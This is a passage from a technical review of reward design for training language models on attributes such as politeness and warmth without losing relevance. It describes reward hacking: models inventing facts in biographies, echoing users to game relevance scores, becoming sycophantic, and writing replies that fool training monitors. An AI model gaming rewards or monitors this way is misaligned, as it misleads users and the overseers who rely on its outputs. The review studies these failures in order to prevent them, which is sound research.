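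Mixing personas into the training avoided the loss and made accuracy depend less on which persona the prompt described. It also raised role-play consistency above its starting level, which is harder to explain. The reward ignored the persona, so under the theory a style can gain only by producing more correct answers, and role-play has no correct answers. Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for the role-play scores, so it would take repeated runs to tell whether either the fall of 0.13 or the rise of 0.22 is real.

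## Training methods that protect relevance and quality

Developers who want to raise one attribute without losing quality can limit how far the policy moves, add quality to the reward, combine the scores differently or replace the scorer. Su and colleagues instead let the model change only style words. Researchers have tested most of these methods on general preferences, mathematics or summaries, and only a few on politeness, warmth or emotion, so the best results below may not hold for attribute rewards.

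### Limiting how far the policy moves

Raising the KL coefficient or shortening the training run guards against scoring errors that appear only in unusual replies, though not against a scorer with rare but enormous errors. Neither method requires new data, but both limit good changes as well as bad ones.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness, with and without a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each version with the same opponent, a model trained with the researchers' own reward model. On harmlessness prompts, the opponent won 64% to 70% of comparisons against the unpenalised versions and 25% to 38% against the penalised ones. On helpfulness prompts, the penalty helped two models and hurt the other two, including Llama 3, against which the opponent's win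 rate rose from 40.5% to 63.1%. A KL penalty that improves harmlessness can therefore be too strong for helpfulness.

Developers also have to train with several KL coefficients to find the right penalty strength because, as Rita and colleagues point out, nobody can predict a coefficient's effect before training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained models without a penalty and scored them with a gold reward model to find out when a reward model stopped being useful. A company that wants politer replies has no gold model and would have to pay people to rate replies from many stages of training.

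A small KL penalty may be enough to prevent over-optimisation if the reward model is harder to exploit. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models conservatively, for example by taking the lowest score. With PPO, this always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. The ensemble requires running several reward models on every reply. Reward models trained on the same labels may also share a bias, such as a preference for length, which taking the lowest score would not remove.

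### Adding a second reward

Developers can also score the quality they want to preserve and train on a weighted sum of the rewards, $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$. The extra reward targets failures that a single-attribute scorer cannot detect. Experiments must include a model trained on the attribute alone to show that the extra reward protects that quality.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* includes that comparison. Its system, LUSTER, helps users with tasks such as making a booking. One reward is the simulated user's emotion after each reply, scored +1, 0 or −1. The other estimates how much a reply improves the chances of completing the task. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, from 3,000 simulated conversations per version:

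| Training | Tasks completed | User sentiment | Details omitted or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| SFT, then emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| SFT, then success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| SFT, then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion reward alone made users happier but lowered task completion by nearly six points. That loss is more than four standard errors, if the only uncertainty is in the sample of conversations. Adding the success reward removed the loss but left only about a sixth of the gain in sentiment. The difference in task completion between the last two rows is too small to show that the emotion reward helped users complete tasks.

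With a second base model, Phi-3.5-mini, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, so rewarding emotion did not always reduce task success. With both rewards, the model completed 51.2% of tasks, but sentiment was slightly lower than with the success reward alone (0.316 against 0.324). In a human test of the Llama system, with just under 100 usable ratings per version, users rated their own sentiment at 4.22 out of 5 for the version trained on both rewards and 4.05 for a version with no emotion training or reinforcement learning. The test did not include the version trained on the emotion reward alone, so it does not show whether adding the success reward protected quality.

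Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, used five rewards to train GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, to reply as a therapist. They gave a weight of 1.2 to matching the therapist's emotion, 1.1 each to text quality and relevance, and 0.7 each to empathy and positive sentiment. A judge's average rating for relevance was 1.83 out of 5 after this training, compared with 1.74 after supervised fine-tuning. They did not train a model with a single reward, so the results cannot show whether the relevance reward prevented a loss of relevance.

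A model can exploit a relevance reward by paraphrasing the user's message. Zhang and Ive measured relevance as the similarity in meaning between the reply and the user's message, so a paraphrase scores higher than most other replies. When a user said that an ex kept texting and that they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect they gave relevance too much weight. A lower weight would reduce the reward for paraphrasing, but a paraphrase would still score higher on relevance than many useful answers.

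### A reward with every component in place

Even a reward that covers detail, accuracy and general quality can produce worse text. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward added three scores between 0 and 1:

- detail, the number of checkable claims divided by 15, with a maximum of 1;
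- correctness, the share of those claims that an excerpt from Wikipedia supported;
- quality, a judge model's rating.

The researchers also subtracted a penalty for very simple prose, because earlier models had learned to write that way. They trained one set of ten models with equal weights and another with the weight on detail doubled.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
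| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, with the best judge as monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of the claims. Before training, a biography contained four or five claims, of which the excerpt supported about one. Equal weights produced five or six claims, nearly three of them supported. Double weight on detail produced more than 14 claims, fewer than two of them supported. The model had learned to fill its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

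The equal-weight reward also favours invention, so the doubled weight on detail is only part of the explanation. If detail is counted once, the invented biographies still score 1.46, while the three scores for the equal-weight biographies add up to 1.40, and the penalty for simple prose can only lower that. The equal-weight models presumably stayed more accurate because they started from short biographies and 200 training steps were too few to reach the higher-scoring strategy, though they might have reached it in a longer run.

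Wong and colleagues consider inventing facts a poor strategy, since a biography full of true facts would score even higher. But a model with 4 billion parameters may not have learned 15 facts about each person that also appear in the excerpt. If it hasn't, detail and correctness conflict for that model, and the reward favours detail.

The researchers then tried to stop the inventions without changing the weights. They used a monitor, either a judge model or a classifier reading the model's internal activations, to flag suspicious replies during training. Simply penalising flagged replies did not help. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging suppressed the behaviour, but correctness remained well below the level reached with equal weights. Even the best version of the activation-based monitor helped only slightly. In a coding task, a monitor's accuracy before training did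 not reliably predict its usefulness, because the policy learned to write replies that the monitor misjudged. Giving the model easier problems made reward hacking less common. The researchers conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training task.

### Normalising several rewards in GRPO

The weights in a sum may also have less effect than a developer expects. GRPO divides by the spread of the total scores in each group, which discards some information about the separate rewards. Suppose a scorer gives 1 or 0 for politeness and 1 or 0 for relevance, and the model samples two replies, one of which fails both tests. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other reply passes one test or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish replies with the same weighted sum, whatever their individual scores.

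Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward before adding them. For reply $j$, the advantage becomes

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Before that step, passing both tests in the example now gives an advantage of +2, and passing one gives +1. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

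GDPO does not preserve every difference between replies. If three replies score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues use this example, but say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

For attribute rewards, separate normalisation can also magnify noise. Suppose three replies have politeness scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 and relevance scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Adding the two scores before normalising gives advantages of −1.26, +0.08 and +1.18, so training discourages the irrelevant first reply. Normalising each score before adding gives −0.05, −1.11 and +1.16. A difference of 0.02 in politeness has almost cancelled the first reply's penalty for irrelevance, and training instead discourages the second reply, which is fairly relevant. Normalising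 first makes more sense when one reward has a much larger numerical range than the other and both ranges are meaningful.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting goals can interfere with each other's updates. Liu and colleagues' own experiments show another limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with separate rewards for correctness and for keeping to the limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. In a smaller model, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, and models tended to learn the easier reward first. Politeness may well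 be similarly easy to learn, since a stock phrase can make a reply polite.

### Keeping quality above a floor

A constraint lets developers specify how much quality they need instead of guessing a weight. With $a$ the attribute score, $h$ the quality score and $b$ the lowest acceptable average quality, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[a]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\ge b.$$

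The usual algorithm gives quality an adjustable weight $\mu\ge0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between two steps. It trains the policy on $a+\mu h$, and then updates

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(b-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h])\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight on quality rises while quality is below the floor and falls when there is some to spare. For a fixed $\mu$, the best policy is the exponential formula from before with $a+\mu h$ as the reward, so the constraint amounts to a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during training. As with any weighted sum, raising $\mu$ never lowers expected quality under the best policy.

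Safe RLHF is the best-known method of this type. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a set limit. For attribute training, the same method would maximise a politeness score while keeping the average relevance score above a set minimum.

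The earlier example with four replies shows the difference from a fixed weighted sum. The two replies that matter are the stylish, relevant one (style 0.70, relevance 0.90) and the stock phrase (style 0.95, relevance 0.20). With weights of 1 on style and 0.2 on relevance, the stock phrase scores 0.99 and the relevant reply 0.88. Multiplying style by relevance reverses the order, giving 0.19 and 0.63. At strong pressure, with $\beta=0.02$, the best policies are:

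| Objective | Share of stock phrase | Mean style | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style + 0.2 × relevance | 91% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Style, with mean relevance at least 0.78 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Style, with mean relevance at least 0.88 | 3% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Style × relevance | 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The first minimum is the original model's relevance. The multiplier has to be between 0.31 and 0.37 to meet both minimums, and a developer setting weights by hand could easily miss such a narrow range.

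Because the first floor constrains only the average, a policy can meet it and still give the stock phrase one time in six. Across many conversations, excellent answers to easy questions could offset irrelevant answers to complaints. Some later methods require more than a good average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of harm scores as well as their mean.

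*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that the alternating algorithm's guarantees hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not feasible. The paper replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the constraint is violated. For relevance, the penalty would be $\nu\max(0,\,b-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h])$. In the example, any $\nu$ above 0.31 would enforce the 0.78 floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy converges.

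*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested maximising safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor. On learned scales, training raised helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the −0.647 floor, and safety from −1.90 to −1.60. The results were similar on 7,000 other prompts. However, the policy only chose between two existing answers to each prompt, so it could not generate new replies that exploited the scorers. The results also rely on the same kind of learned scores that the method optimised.

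Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop each reward model's score from rising past the point where it remains useful. The constraints' multipliers serve as weights that change during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* re-implemented a version in which the multipliers can range from −1 to 1, so training can push a score back down once it is too high. In that re-implementation, the original update rule reacted too slowly and left the multipliers high long after the policy had met the constraints. The method also needs to know where each score stops being useful. Finding these points usually takes extra training runs scored by a gold model, but Moskovitz and colleagues propose a way to search for them within a single run.

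### Multiplying rewards

When the reward is the product of the attribute score and quality, $R=a\,h$, a high attribute score adds little to the reward if quality is low. Raising the style score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward of a reply with relevance 0.90, but only 0.02 if relevance is 0.20. The product is calculated separately for each reply, so good replies elsewhere cannot make up for an irrelevant one, whereas they can under a constraint on average quality.

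Wong and colleagues did not try a product, but multiplying detail by correctness would also have ranked the biographies differently. The product is about 0.18 for the equal-weight models and 0.11 for the ones that invented facts. For biographies with at most 15 claims, it equals the number of supported claims divided by 15. A biography with three true claims therefore scores the same with or without 12 false ones, so training would still need a separate reward for accuracy.

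A gated reward is a stricter version, in which the attribute counts only if quality reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R=h+\begin{cases}a&\text{if }h\ge t\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The untrained model had scored 55.4%, so training reduced accuracy without the gate and slightly improved it with the gate. The gate also increased the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model. On the other four mathematics tests, the gate raised accuracy by only about 0.7 points on average. With the gate, changes to the length weight also had more predictable effects.

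For a dialogue model, the corresponding rule would reward warmth only when an answer is relevant and correct. If no reply in a GRPO group passes the gate, the model learns nothing about warmth from that group, so gates slow learning on difficult prompts. A product or gate also depends on a good relevance scorer. If the scorer in the four-reply example gave the stock phrase more than 0.66 for relevance, perhaps because the phrase repeated the user's words, the product would favour it again.

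A gate also depends on the model being able to pass it. Wong and colleagues trained a medical chatbot on questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, which was right half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75. Before training, the model was right only about a quarter of the time on questions without a suggestion. Agreeing was the easiest way to improve its score, and it became sycophantic. A gate that removed the half points would lower the average for always agreeing to 0.5, but that is still about twice what this model could earn by ignoring the patient, so training would also have to improve its diagnoses.

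### Aiming for the score of a good reply

The methods above still reward the highest attainable attribute score. Rita and colleagues' alternative, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, aims for the score of a human reply, $y_d$, to the same prompt:

$$R(x,y)=-\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

This method is meant to reduce exaggeration. If the human reply has a style score of 0.70, the stylish, relevant reply in the example receives a reward of 0, the stock phrase −0.06 and the plain reply −0.25. Using human replies also lets the target vary between conversations, unlike a single fixed target. Shi and colleagues also varied warmth with the task, but they did so by changing the replies the model imitated.

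Rita and colleagues first tried the method with a reward that is easy to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue Wikipedia articles, rewarding text that a frozen copy of the model considered highly probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced repetitive text that was more probable than the human continuations. With the method, the text was about as probable as human text, even when it ran well beyond the length used in training, and a judge rated its naturalness at 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the original model. For film reviews and summaries, the method performed about as well as carefully tuned KL penalties, without a search for the best coefficient.

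To handle several rewards, the method computes a squared difference for each, standardises the differences and adds them. Rita and colleagues used this for summaries that had to be both good and short, and took the balance between the two from human summaries. This avoids searching for weights, though the standardisation still determines how much each difference counts.

The main drawback of this method is that it requires a suitable human reply for every training prompt. It also trains the model to match the attribute level in those replies, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a model more polite than its examples. Like any target for the attribute alone, it doesn't reward relevance, which needs its own reward or constraint.

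### Scorers that discard irrelevant features

Miao and colleagues' InfoRM tries to keep a reward model from learning features that are irrelevant to the preference it is meant to predict. A language model converts each reply, together with its prompt, into a short vector, $s$, with some random noise. A small network, $g$, then computes the score from the vector. For a preferred reply $w$ and a rejected reply $l$, training maximises

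$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)-\nu\sum_{i\in\{w,l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second makes it costly to store information about a reply in the vector, so a feature tends to survive only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the cost. This is called an information bottleneck.

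Miao and colleagues also found that replies GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking tended to have vectors far from those of the SFT model's replies. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)},$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT model's vectors. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary replies vary little. The researchers' second method, IBL, subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward. It can permit unfamiliar wording that a KL penalty would discourage, as long as the scorer's vector stays in the usual region.

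The same distance can also help developers spot reward hacking during training. If the vectors were normally distributed, about 1% of ordinary replies would fall beyond a certain distance, so a much larger share suggests reward hacking. Developers can use this share to decide when to stop training, without human ratings or a gold model. But the share could also rise because the model has learned to write unusually good replies, since the distance measures only how unusual a reply is.

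GPT-4 judged the results. On helpfulness prompts, models trained with InfoRM won 41% to 76% of comparisons against models trained with a standard scorer and no KL penalty, and lost 9% to 20%. On harmlessness, a standard scorer with a KL penalty was much harder to beat. Against it, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen 2.5, and was slightly behind with Llama 3. Adding the distance penalty gave Qwen a small lead, with 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. The lead was larger with Llama 2, at 42.8% wins and 16.1% losses. Much of the protection therefore comes from restraining the policy, and the scorer alone is not always enough. The distance penalty works only with this type of scorer, because the researchers did not find the same pattern of outliers in standard reward models.

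InfoRM removes only features that do not help predict the labels, so a feature that should not affect the score can remain if it helps predict them. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' empathy data, the better replies were usually longer, so length would have helped predict the labels and could have passed through the bottleneck. Removing this kind of bias requires different labels, such as those from comparisons between replies of equal length.
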